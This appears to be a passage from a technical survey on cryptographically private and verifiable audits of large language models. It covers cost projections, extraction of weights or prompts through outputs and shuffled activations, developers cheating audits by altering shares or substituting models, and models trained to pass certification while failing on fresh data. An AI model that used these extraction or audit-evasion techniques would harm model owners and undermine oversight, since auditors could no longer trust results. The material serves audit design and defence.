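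Rerunning systems under the same conditions, as Chen, Lu and colleagues did, avoids the problem of comparing results from different papers. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) compared CrypTen, Sigma and NEXUS on machines with one A6000 graphics processor each. They calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages, and estimated part of the NEXUS time because its largest layer did not fit in the processor's memory. The table gives their times in seconds for one pass of BERT-base over 128 tokens.

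| Bandwidth, round trip | CrypTen online | CrypTen with preparation | Sigma online | Sigma with preparation | NEXUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s, 0.02 ms | 8.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 149 |
| 1 GB/s, 70 ms | 186 | 187 | 34 | 55 | 149 |
| 70 MB/s, 70 ms | 232 | 243 | 47 | 301 | 149 |

Sigma is fastest on all three networks when only the online phase is counted. When preparation is included, CrypTen is fastest on the local network, Sigma on the fast long-distance link, and NEXUS on the slow one. A claim that one method is faster than another means little unless it specifies the network and whether preparation is included.

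Das and colleagues also looked for the causes of each reported speedup. They found cryptographic progress in 49 of the 62 papers and judged it the main cause in 22, but every speedup also involved some other change, such as a smaller model, a cruder approximation, larger batches, better hardware or a narrower definition of overhead. Their rule almost guarantees this result, because any such change rules out cryptography as the only cause. Assigning the causes also takes judgement, and a second, independent reading produced the same label for only 37 of the 62 papers. The finding is a good reason to distrust a headline such as "five times faster", but it does not show how much of the progress is cryptographic.

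### Stuck at 13 billion parameters

The largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 (Iron), seven billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (Sigma). Das and colleagues found no larger dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) run this way up to July 2026, although public models had passed a trillion parameters by 2025. CryptoMoE ran a model with 16.4 billion parameters that uses only about 2.8 billion of them per token. FLUTE reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the model.

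Systems published since July have not run larger models. Fan and colleagues' THEMIS, from September, and a faster November system described below both run models with eight billion parameters. A November survey, *From Models to Services* (2026), still gives PUMA and BumbleBee, which run models with seven billion, as its examples of large models, and notes that most evaluations use models no larger than BERT.

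The 13-billion figure depends on a dealer and includes only the online phase. The record for two parties without a dealer, with every phase counted, is lower.

### Projections for 70 and 405 billion parameters

Das and colleagues estimated costs at production scale by extrapolating from the published results of one system in each of four families. The table shows the cost of one forward pass, which produces one token.

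| System | What the figures include | Published, 7–13 billion | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma: two parties and a trusted dealer | Online phase only, on GPUs | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |
| Sigma's key material | Fresh keys for each pass | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA: three parties | All phases on a fast local network, but not the first pass over the prompt | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
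| BumbleBee: two-party hybrid | All phases, on CPUs | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS: encryption only | Average over a batch of 32, on four A100 GPUs | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS, one question alone | Batch average multiplied by 32 | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

Some published figures are also uncertain. *From Models to Services* gives about five minutes per token for PUMA, while Das and colleagues use 164 seconds, the time PUMA took to generate a second token after a very short prompt. Their figure for BumbleBee, 832 seconds (about 14 minutes), is well above the eight minutes per token usually quoted for it, presumably because the conditions differed.

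The projections rest on a power law, $\text{cost} \propto P^{\beta}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters. If $\beta = 1$, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much. Sigma's paper reports several model sizes, so Das and colleagues could fit $\beta$ to them. For the key material they found $\beta = 0.72$, which gives

$$419\ \text{GB} \times \left(\frac{70}{13}\right)^{0.72} \approx 1{,}400\ \text{GB}.$$

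In a test, the curve fitted to Sigma's three smaller models gave predictions for the 13-billion-parameter model that were off by 7.7 per cent for time, 2.5 per cent for traffic and 5.3 per cent for keys.

That is a good result for a model about twice as large as the next one down, but 70 billion parameters is five times the size of the largest model measured, and 405 billion is 31 times. Sigma's projections are also more likely to be too low than too high, because between its two largest models, time and key size grew faster than the fitted curve, with an exponent of about 0.8 in model size. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 150 seconds and 1.6 terabytes of keys, and one with 405 billion would need more than ten minutes.

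The other three families have only one large model each, so Das and colleagues had to assume an exponent. Computing time should grow in proportion to $P$. Traffic should grow more slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{P}$, because doubling the width of a layer quadruples its weights but only doubles its activations. For a tenfold increase in $P$, the table multiplies BumbleBee's traffic by about three, which fits this expectation, but PUMA's by ten. At 70 billion parameters, varying the exponent for time from 0.8 to 1.2 gives a range of 17 to 43 minutes for PUMA and 1.5 to 3.7 hours for BumbleBee. No exponent captures an abrupt change, such as a model outgrowing the available memory or needing larger encryption settings. The table is therefore useful for telling minutes from hours, but not for choosing between two systems whose times differ by a factor of two.

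### Keys, bandwidth and batching

Das and colleagues identify three limits that a faster processor would not remove. One is the time needed to send Sigma's key material: 1.4 terabytes over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link takes about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the online computation. In their introduction, they describe such preparation as a one-time step, but it recurs with every pass, as Huang and colleagues confirm.

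Storing keys in advance helps only until the stored keys run out. In tests with a small image classifier over a slow link, Huang and colleagues found that a Sigma-type system could handle about six images per second with keys ready, but only 0.4 per second once it had to wait for new ones. This is easier to manage for an audit with a known number of questions than for a commercial service, because the dealer knows how many keys to make.

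Bandwidth also limits the online phase. At 70 billion parameters, the interactive systems exchange 18 to 58 GB per token. Sending that much data over a 100-megabit-per-second link takes 24 to 77 minutes per token, however fast the machines are.

The third limit is that NEXUS reaches 7.6 minutes per pass only by processing 32 questions together, and a lone question takes about as long as the whole batch. An auditor can fill a batch from a fixed list of questions, but not if each question depends on the previous answer. Batching helps interactive protocols mainly over long distances. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a very fast long-distance link, a batch of 128 raised CrypTen's throughput on BERT-base 51 times. On a local network, Sigma's throughput rose only from about 0.43 to 0.50 questions per second, so batching would do little to shorten the 115 seconds projected above.

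### Compared with ordinary inference

An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. Compared with that baseline, Das and colleagues put the overhead of private inference at 1,000 to 100,000 times. Al Badawi and colleagues give a factor of about 10,000 for CKKS alone, which is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Rajore and colleagues' factor of about 230 for Llama2-7B falls below the range, but it applies to a protocol with preprocessing on a fast connection. The slowdown also depends on which ordinary run is used for comparison. A graphics processor answering a single question spends most of its time loading weights, and could answer many more at once in little extra time. Private inference therefore looks even slower when compared with a busy commercial server.

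Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that encrypted inference is still impractical for many applications where a person is waiting for the answer. An auditor can often wait days for a result, so total time and money matter more than the delay on each question.

The monetary cost of private inference does not track its running time. Huang and colleagues estimated costs from Amazon's prices and found that data transfer made up most of the bill for the interactive protocols, while processors were the main expense for homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic encryption used the most energy in most settings, and CrypTen used the least. When small models ran over long distances, machines waiting for messages used up to half of CrypTen's energy.

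### What GPUs and dedicated chips have delivered

Encrypted inference has become much faster since NEXUS, largely through better software for ordinary graphics processors (GPUs). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that divides an encrypted computation among several GPUs, deciding where to run each piece based on how long it takes on the actual machine. With this compiler, THOR's program for BERT-base took 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with the 602 seconds THOR's designers had reported on the same type of GPU.

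You and colleagues also measured Llama-3-8B on a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens, preceded by two public ones.

| GPU | Time on one | Time on eight |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 133.1 s | 35.5 s |
| A100 | 156.7 s | 41.2 s |
| H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |

The compiler accounts for only part of this speed. You et al. rebuilt a method by Park et al., who had already reported 116 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 and 20 seconds on eight. The new system is 1.36 times as fast on one of these processors and slightly slower on eight. Fan et al. used a different method and needed 366 seconds on one H100, almost four times as long as You et al. An ordinary pass on an H100 takes at least about 5 milliseconds, the time needed to read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory, so even the faster encrypted systems take up to 20,000 times as long.

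Eight processors run a single pass less than four times as fast as one, because long chains of bootstrapping must run in order and the processors must exchange data. Bootstrapping one ciphertext is only 1.75 times as fast on eight A100s as on one, and splitting the work across the RTX 4090s doesn't speed it up. With many independent questions, the developer should give each processor its own. Eight H100s would then finish a question every 12 seconds on average, instead of every 25.

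The speedups reported for dedicated hardware come from simulations. In *FHECore*, Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues (2026) propose adding a unit for homomorphic encryption to an ordinary GPU. AI chips increasingly specialize in numbers of 8 bits or fewer, whereas CKKS needs exact arithmetic on 32-bit or 64-bit integers. In their simulations of an A100, the new unit made whole programs 2.12 times as fast and halved bootstrapping time, while enlarging the chip by 2.4 per cent.

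Chips built only for encryption could be much faster than GPUs. In simulation, one called SHARP classifies a small image in 99 milliseconds, while an A100 GPU took 4.9 seconds. But the SHARP result assumes that all the data is already close to the processor. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System*, simulated SHARP fetching its encryption keys from a networked disk. The same task took 132 times as long, or about 13 seconds, and another program took 357 times as long. GPUs took at most 22 times as long, because they process data more slowly to begin with.

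An audit needs only one set of keys, which could stay in memory, so it would avoid the worst of this. But the encoded weights of a large transformer would not fit there, so the chip would have to load them during the computation. In April 2026, Huang and colleagues knew of no such chip on the market. Daksha and colleagues explain that designing one takes years and millions of dollars, and that new algorithms may make it obsolete. An auditor planning a test in the next year or two should expect to use GPUs.

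### Two audits and an agent task

Suppose an auditor asks a 70-billion-parameter model 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question needs one forward pass, because the auditor only compares the scores of the possible answers. In a second audit, the model writes a free-form answer of 200 tokens to each question, which takes 200,000 passes. The table uses Das and colleagues' projections and assumes the passes run one after another, or in batches of 32 where stated.

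| System | 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 1,000 answers of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma, online phase only | 32 hours | 266 days |
| NEXUS, batches of 32 | 5 days | 2.9 years |
| PUMA | 19 days | 10 years |
| BumbleBee | 96 days | 52 years |
| NEXUS, one question at a time | 167 days | 91 years |

PUMA's projected time for the multiple-choice test is too low because it omits the pass over the prompt, which is the only computation the test requires.

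Sigma is less practical than its 32 hours suggest because the test needs 1.4 petabytes of keys, enough to fill 47 hard disks of 30 terabytes each. Sending them over a 9.4-gigabit link would take two weeks. At the two cents per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues use for a fast connection, the transfer would cost $28,000, which a serious audit could afford.

The free answers would require sending 280 petabytes, which would take seven and a half years over the same link and cost $5.6 million. These figures assume every new token requires as much work as a 128-token prompt. A version of Sigma that stored the attention keys and values of earlier tokens should need less, but its published measurements do not cover that case.

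More machines would shorten both audits, since the questions are independent. Ten pairs of machines could finish the free-form answers in about 27 days. The number of keys would stay the same, and each answer would still take at least 6.4 hours, because the model has to generate its 200 tokens one after another.

For multiple-choice tests, the newer encryption software looks at least as practical as Sigma if the auditor only wants to hide its questions. The weights would sit unencrypted on the developer's machines. If You and colleagues' time for Llama-3-8B grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 14 minutes per question on one H100. Eight H100s working on separate questions would finish all 1,000 in about 29 hours, with no dealer and very little traffic. These figures are a rough extrapolation from a single model size.

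Private inference is much harder for long tasks. An agent that writes text, calls tools and reads the results may produce 100,000 tokens in one attempt at a task. At 115 seconds per token, that attempt would take 133 days and use 140 petabytes of keys. More machines would not help much, since every step depends on the one before it. Park and colleagues measured 33 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model under encryption, and even at that speed the attempt would take 38 days.

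Both estimates are optimistic because they leave out the growing context. In BERT-base, Gong and colleagues found that encrypted activations take up 0.67 GB with 128 tokens and at least 53 GB with 2,048, so 16 times as many tokens need about 80 times as much memory. An agent's context can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

In most encrypted systems, the auditor would also have to stay connected for the whole task to decrypt the scores after each pass, pick the next token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, removed this step by having the server pick each token under encryption. Running GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on one H100, their system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for a further token. At that rate, an answer of 200 tokens would take more than 30 hours.

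## What the auditor can still learn about the weights

A protocol can meet the definition of security and still expose the model through its agreed output. For example, if that output is a thousand answers, the auditor may be able to build a copy of the model from them. An enclave has the same limit because it returns the same answers. In both cases, the developer has to restrict the output to prevent this leak. An enclave may also leak information through timing or power use, a risk that none of the enclave schemes surveyed in *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yaluhin, 2026) addresses.

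### How much each kind of access reveals

Suppose a toy model has three secret weights, $w = (2, -1, 3)$, and answers "yes" if the score $w \cdot x$ is positive. The auditor submits $x = (1, 1, 1)$.

The model outputs "yes", so the auditor knows that the weights have a positive sum, which rules out about half of the possibilities. If the auditor also sees the score, 4, it has an exact equation, $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 4$, and the scores for two more well-chosen inputs give it all three weights. The gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is $w$, so a single gradient also reveals all three.

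A transformer is much harder to solve for because it has non-linear functions between its matrix products. Seeing the activations removes much of that difficulty, because the auditor can then solve for one weight matrix at a time with linear algebra, as it could with the unmasked products of a hybrid protocol. Gradients can reveal even more. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) cites a 2019 result in which gradients were enough to copy a two-layer network almost bit for bit, but adds that such methods do not scale to production language models.

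The auditor cannot learn more bits about the weights than it receives, so the number of bits it receives is a rough upper limit on the leak. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up 16 GB. The table assumes 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each and 16-bit numbers.

| What the auditor receives | Size |
|---|---|
| The number of correct answers | 10 bits |
| The text of the answers | 1 MB |
| Activations from one layer | 4 GB |
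| Activations from all 32 layers | 131 GB |
| One gradient for all the weights | 16 GB |

The actual leak is smaller because much of this data is redundant. But the limit applies only to recovering the exact weights. An auditor could also use distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the answers. This requires only text and can produce a useful copy even if none of the weights match.

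### Part of a production model, through its API

Carlini and colleagues recovered exact weights from commercial models using only their APIs. They targeted the last layer, which multiplies a hidden vector by a large matrix to produce one logit per token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but a model's hidden vector has only a few thousand entries, so the lists of logits vary in only a few thousand independent directions. Someone who collects enough lists can count these directions to find the model's width. The same calculation gives the last weight matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

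OpenAI's API did not return full lists of logits, but users could reconstruct them because it reported probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. They found that ada had a width of 1,024 and babbage a width of 2,048, and recovered ada's last layer for $4 and babbage's for $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths were correct.

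OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper does not say exactly what they changed, but it suggests several defences, such as removing the option to adjust token scores or not letting users combine that option with reported probabilities.

The last layer of Llama-3-8B holds about 525 million of the model's eight billion weights, or 7 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers and did not think that knowing the last layer had immediate practical consequences.

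Private inference can nevertheless make this leak worse. An auditor who decrypts the logits to pick each token gets the full lists of logits that OpenAI's API withheld. For a model with a width of 4,096, nine answers of 500 tokens would provide enough lists to recover the output layer, although the errors in CKKS would make the result less exact. The developer can avoid this by picking each token inside the protocol, which takes more computation, or by releasing only the scores of the permitted answers to a multiple-choice question.

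### Copying a hidden adapter

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information leaks during private fine-tuning. The base model, RoBERTa-large, is public, and the developer keeps a LoRA adapter secret. The adapter has rank 4 and modifies two matrices in each of the last eight layers, so it has about 131,000 parameters. The other party, here called the auditor, supplies the training examples.

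Xie and colleagues examined three earlier protocols that hide the adapter but reveal some intermediate results to the auditor at every training step. SAP reveals hidden representations, which are activations from the adapted layers, while PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning reveal only logits. Xie and colleagues' own protocol reveals neither. In their experiments, the developer first trained the adapter on up to 4,000 of its own examples, and the protocol then trained it for another 1,000 steps on 16 examples per class from the auditor. The auditor then trained a separate adapter to reproduce the values revealed in the last step.

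The table shows how often the copy and the original gave the same answer on test inputs. The two tasks were judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. As a baseline, the auditor trained a model on its own examples without seeing any revealed values.

| What the auditor used | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own examples only | 88.1–90.6% | 72.0–72.4% |
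| Logits for its training examples | 91.0–93.2% | 66.7–69.1% |
| Logits, with 512 public sentences added | 94.3–97.8% | 82.9–87.8% |
| Hidden representations of 32 examples | 99.2% | 93.0% |

The abstract's figure of about 94 per cent for logits is the SecP-Tuning result on film reviews. To reach it, the auditor must add public sentences to the training batch as extra questions. Without them, the logits helped only a little on film reviews and not at all on sentence pairs. The film-review results are also less impressive than they look, because the baseline already agreed with the original about nine times out of ten. Sentence pairs are the better test, and the hidden representations raised agreement on them from 72 to 93 per cent.

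The amount of data revealed helps explain these differences. For 32 film reviews, the logits are 64 numbers, or 1,088 with the extra sentences. The hidden representations contain at least 32,768 numbers, counting one token per review. Using values from the last 100 steps instead of one raised agreement by at most 2.5 percentage points, so revealing such values only occasionally would not protect the adapter.

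None of this breaks the three protocols' security proofs, because those proofs allow the protocols to reveal these values. Xie and colleagues describe every revealed value that depends on the adapter as the answer to a query to the adapter.

A whole secret model is far harder to copy than this adapter. The auditor could run RoBERTa-large itself, so it had to work out only the adapter's contribution. If the base model is secret too, the auditor cannot run any of it, and an eight-billion-parameter model has about 61,000 times as many unknown numbers as the adapter. Matching a model's answers to a question with two possible answers is also much easier than reproducing its free text. The 99.2 per cent result therefore shows a direct risk to a company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the adapter secret, but it does not show that an auditor could copy a frontier model from 32 examples.

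### Remedies and their price

**Returning only scores** reduces the leak the most. A report that the model answered 620 of 1,000 questions correctly contains at most 10 bits. But the auditor cannot read the answers, so it might miss an ambiguous question, a grading error or signs that the model recognised the test. If the answers are free text, the protocol also has to grade them, perhaps by running a second model under encryption. As a compromise, the protocol could release a small random sample of the answers.

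An auditor who can choose the scoring rule freely can recover activations from the scores. With the private probe described earlier, the auditor submits a secret vector $p$ and learns only $p \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector. If $p = (1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, the score is the first entry of $h$, so 4,096 such probes, one for each entry, reveal a whole vector of that length. The developer could require the auditor to commit to a few probes in advance, or release only a probe's average score over many questions.

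**Query limits** are easier to enforce in an audit than on a public API, where a customer can open several accounts. The developer can count the auditor's encrypted queries without reading them. A limit works reasonably well when the auditor receives text, because each answer reveals little, but badly when the auditor receives activations. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an early scheme revealed activations and relied on a query limit that later work showed to be insufficient. A strict limit also prevents the auditor from following up on a strange answer, which is often how an investigation makes progress.

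**Added noise** affects audits that rely on single results much more than those that rely on averages. Suppose each question gets a score from 0 to 100 and the protocol adds random noise of about 10 points. The average over 1,000 questions is then off by only about 0.3 points, but a single result, such as the model's reaction to one suspected trigger phrase, may be too noisy to interpret. The protocol would have to give a repeated question the same noise each time, because otherwise the auditor could ask it many times and average the noise away. It would also have to hide the noise from the auditor, who could otherwise subtract it.

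**Agreeing on the analysis beforehand** lets the developer work out what the result could reveal. The two sides write the analysis into the protocol, which releases only the final result. The auditor can keep its questions and probe vectors secret, but it has to disclose the kind of test. This works well for a standard test of dangerous capabilities, but poorly for an open-ended search, where the auditor doesn't yet know what it is looking for. In that case, the auditor could develop its method on an open model first, then ask the developer to approve a small number of further analyses as results come in.

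The developer could also detect suspicious questions, as some API providers do, but only if it can read them. If the audit hides the questions, the developer has to rely on I/O limits like those above.

### Schemes that leave some values unprotected

Some designers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. They let one party compute the non-linear functions on unencrypted activations, which takes two rounds of messages however complex the function is. *PermLLM* (2024) describes a system that takes about three seconds per token for a model with six billion parameters, even over a long-distance connection.

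Unencrypted activations would expose the weights, so the protocol shuffles the activations into a random order before sending them. The receiving party can still apply GELU or softmax, and the other party then restores the order. A vector of just 100 numbers has about $10^{158}$ possible orders, too many for anyone to guess the right one. *PermLLM* concedes only that an attacker with exponential computing power could, in theory, try every possible input until one matched.

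Li, Wang and colleagues recovered the weights of Pythia-70m and GPT-2, two small language models, without having to guess the shuffled order. They followed the protocol exactly and spent about a dollar on queries. Shuffling changes the order of the numbers but not their values, which left enough information to match up results from different queries. The recovered weights were also in a shuffled order, but a model with consistently reordered weights works just like the original.

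The copies were imperfect at first. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.11 on a standard text collection, and its copy initially had 47.92. After at most six minutes of fine-tuning, the copy reached 21.15. The method becomes less accurate as models grow, and the experiments do not show that it works on a model with billions of weights. A developer who relied on this limit for protection would be assuming that the attack will not improve.

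Shuffling can also expose the auditor's questions. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from the shuffled hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Even with the most thorough shuffling they tested, they perfectly recovered between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent of 1,000 prompts, depending on the model and layer. The prompts had at most 50 tokens. The attacker must run the model, which a developer can always do.

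Because of these two attacks, a shuffling scheme cannot safely send the activations to either party. If the developer receives them, it can recover the auditor's questions. PermLLM avoids this by sending them to the user, but in an audit the user is the auditor, who then has the data needed to attack the weights.

In STIP, the developer shuffles the weights and gives them to a separate server, which runs the model on inputs that the user has shuffled to match. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the server can recover the original inputs. The weights are poorly protected too, because they still work when shuffled. The server does not receive the embedding table, but in many models that table is the same matrix as the last layer, which the server has in shuffled form.

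*CENTAUR* (2024) had already reported that attackers could recover more than 90 per cent of the private data from intermediate results that earlier shuffling schemes exposed. Its system added secret sharing to prevent this but still revealed shuffled activations at the non-linear functions, and Thomas and colleagues found that their attack applied to it too.

The same team then proposed *Cascade* (2025), which divides the hidden states by token among several machines so that no machine sees the whole prompt. *Hidden No More*, the conference version of their attack paper, presents Cascade as resistant to the new attack and other known ones, which is a weaker assurance than a cryptographic proof. Cascade is designed to protect prompts when the weights are open, so it does not solve the developer's problem of keeping the weights secret in an audit.

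FLUTE, which is based on function secret sharing, reached 70 billion parameters by protecting only part of the transformer, so Das and colleagues leave it out of their main size comparison. The attacks described here did not target FLUTE, so they do not show that it is broken. Whether it suits an audit depends on which parts are unprotected and who can see them. If the auditor receives some layers in the clear, it can use those weights to study the rest. The remaining secret then starts to resemble an adapter on a known base, which is easier to copy.

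## Proving that the audited model is the real one

A developer could submit a safer model to a private audit than the one its customers use. The auditor would see only ciphertexts or secret shares, which look equally random for either model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version of this problem, in which a hosting company replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one without telling the user.

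To trust the result, the auditor has to know that both sides followed the protocol, that the audited weights were the ones the developer had committed to beforehand, and that the model customers use has those same weights. Each needs its own evidence, because a developer can follow the protocol with the wrong model or commit to a model that it never releases.

### Catching a party that breaks the rules

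Most private inference systems assume semi-honest parties, so they do not check whether a party computed its messages correctly. Suppose a model's final scores are 5 for complying with a dangerous request and 2 for refusing, and the developer and auditor each hold a share of both scores. The developer adds 10 to its own share of the score for refusing before sending it. The auditor adds up the shares, gets 12 for refusing and records a refusal. It cannot detect the change, because a share can be any number. Under homomorphic encryption, the developer could encrypt an answer of its own and send that back.

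A maliciously secure MPC protocol prevents this by giving each shared number a tag. The parties hold shares of a random key $\alpha$, which none of them knows, and for every value $x$ they also hold shares of the tag $\alpha x$. Take a modulus of 4,093, a value of 24 and a key of 1,000. The tag is 24,000, which is 3,535 modulo 4,093. A party that adds 10 to the value would also have to add $10\alpha$, or 1,814, to the tag, but it does not know $\alpha$. A random guess passes once in 4,093 tries, and real systems use much larger numbers. (The modulus here is prime because with 4,096, a change of 2,048 would pass whenever $\alpha$ is even.)

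Mosformer, by Cheng and colleagues, combines such tags with duplicated work. The developer and the auditor split the weights and inputs among three servers, and the protocol tolerates one server that breaks the rules. Each server prepares function-secret-sharing keys for the other two. A correct pair of keys expands into shares of a list with a single 1 at a secret position, so the recipients first check that the list adds up to 1 and that the position is right. Every pair of servers then carries out each comparison, and a tag check on the combined result exposes any error that one server introduced.

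Cheng and colleagues removed these checks to measure how much time they add. The table shows their times for BERT-base with 128 tokens over a 1-gigabit local network, along with times for two semi-honest systems they ran on the same machines.

| System | Online | Preparation | Data, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | 185 s | – | 6 GB |
| SHAFT | 171 s | 39 s | 15 GB |
| Mosformer without the checks | 20 s | 323 s | 42 GB |
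| Mosformer | 59 s | 548 s | 72 GB |

The checks triple the online time and add about 70 per cent to the preparation. Mosformer is still the fastest of the three systems online, but with preparation included it takes ten minutes, about three times as long as SHAFT or BumbleBee. It also needs a third server. Cheng and colleagues call malicious security between two parties an open challenge for transformers.

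Mosformer stops when a check fails, but it does not guarantee that the honest parties learn who cheated. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) consider this too weak for an audit, because a party could sabotage the audit without consequences. Their framework, Arc, requires an MPC protocol that identifies whoever caused the stop. Otherwise, a developer who dislikes how a test is going could stop it and blame a fault.

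### Committing to one set of weights

Even under malicious security, a developer can substitute a different model at the start, because the protocol does not restrict which model a party enters. The developer therefore has to fix its model beforehand with a commitment. To make one, the developer feeds the weights and a random number into a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, and the developer cannot find a second set of weights that produces the same fingerprint.

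A zero-knowledge proof then lets the developer show that the committed weights produced a given answer, without revealing them. A simple audit has four steps:

1. The developer publishes $c = H(w, r)$, where $w$ stands for the weights, $r$ for the random number and $H$ for the hash function.
2. The auditor sends a question $x$.
3. The developer runs the model $f$ and returns the answer $y$, with a proof that it knows some $w$ and $r$ for which $H(w,r) = c$ and $f(w,x) = y$.
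4. The auditor checks the proof using only $c$, $x$ and $y$.

A developer who used other weights could not produce a valid proof without breaking the cryptography. The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond the answer. As in MPC, this means that a simulator could have fabricated the proof without the weights.

Checking a proof takes far less work than running the model, because the proof system turns the computation into polynomials and tests them at random points. For example, both sides of $(2+4t)(5+3t) = 10+26t+12t^2$, the product that illustrated Iron's packing, equal 780 at $t = 7$. If the developer had claimed 27 instead of 26, the right side would be 787. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so if the auditor picks $t$ at random from a huge range, a false claim almost never passes. For softmax and activation functions, the developer proves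 that every input-output pair appears in a public table.

The developer also has to disguise the polynomial values that it reveals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system without this disguise and estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak the weights of a closed model.

### From image classifiers to 400 billion parameters

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a complete audit system, ZkAudit, from these parts. The developer commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and answers each audit request with a proof. They tested it on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking whether the recommender suppressed a given film cost about $11 in computing, and comparing about 1,000 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. An audit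 that retrained the recommender under changed conditions cost $8,456. The developer has to reveal the architecture, and a proof of correct training does not protect against earlier tampering with the training data.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning of language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, hiding both the weights and the training data. This could matter if the developer does the fine-tuning in an audit, because the developer could otherwise skip most of the training and return a model that seems hard to misuse. Proving one training step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. At the upper end, 1,000 such steps would take about nine days, and practical fine-tuning usually processes several examples per step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a later system for proving training, took 15.7 to 130.6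 seconds to prove the operations it covers for 512 tokens, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, excluding the time to commit to the weights.

By 2024, proofs of inference had reached much larger models, and a system called zkLLM could handle up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that it took 388 seconds to prove one inference. The paper proposes a lighter method that checks a small random part of the computation. This takes milliseconds, but each check reveals some of the weights.

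The largest language model proved by late 2026 appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The system is FlashProve, released in November with Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). (ZK-DeepSeek, from *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), is a provable version of a DeepSeek model, and some DeepSeek models are larger than Maverick, so the record is not certain.)

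Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve hides the weights and takes 70 to 95 times as long as ordinary inference. This overhead is well below that of private inference. Solberg reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each. At that rate, 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours.

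By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one after the prompt, which is enough for multiple-choice questions. For longer answers, an optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply the developer has cut short passes as complete. Solberg's Sable covers whole replies, including sampling and where the model stops. It takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B on one graphics processor, but without the disguise it suits only open models.

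Both systems produce proofs about an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the software and with how many queries the model processes at once. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, and FlashProve's integer version of Maverick does so at 91 to 93 per cent. Because the two versions differ, an auditor who gets a proof about the integer version still has to find out which version customers use.

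### Training a model to pass

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest developer can obtain a valid certificate for a bad model. They manipulated the training data to produce a model that many existing schemes would certify as more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data, although it was less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh samples of the same kind. The proofs were sound, but the schemes were vulnerable because they certified performance on one fixed set of data.

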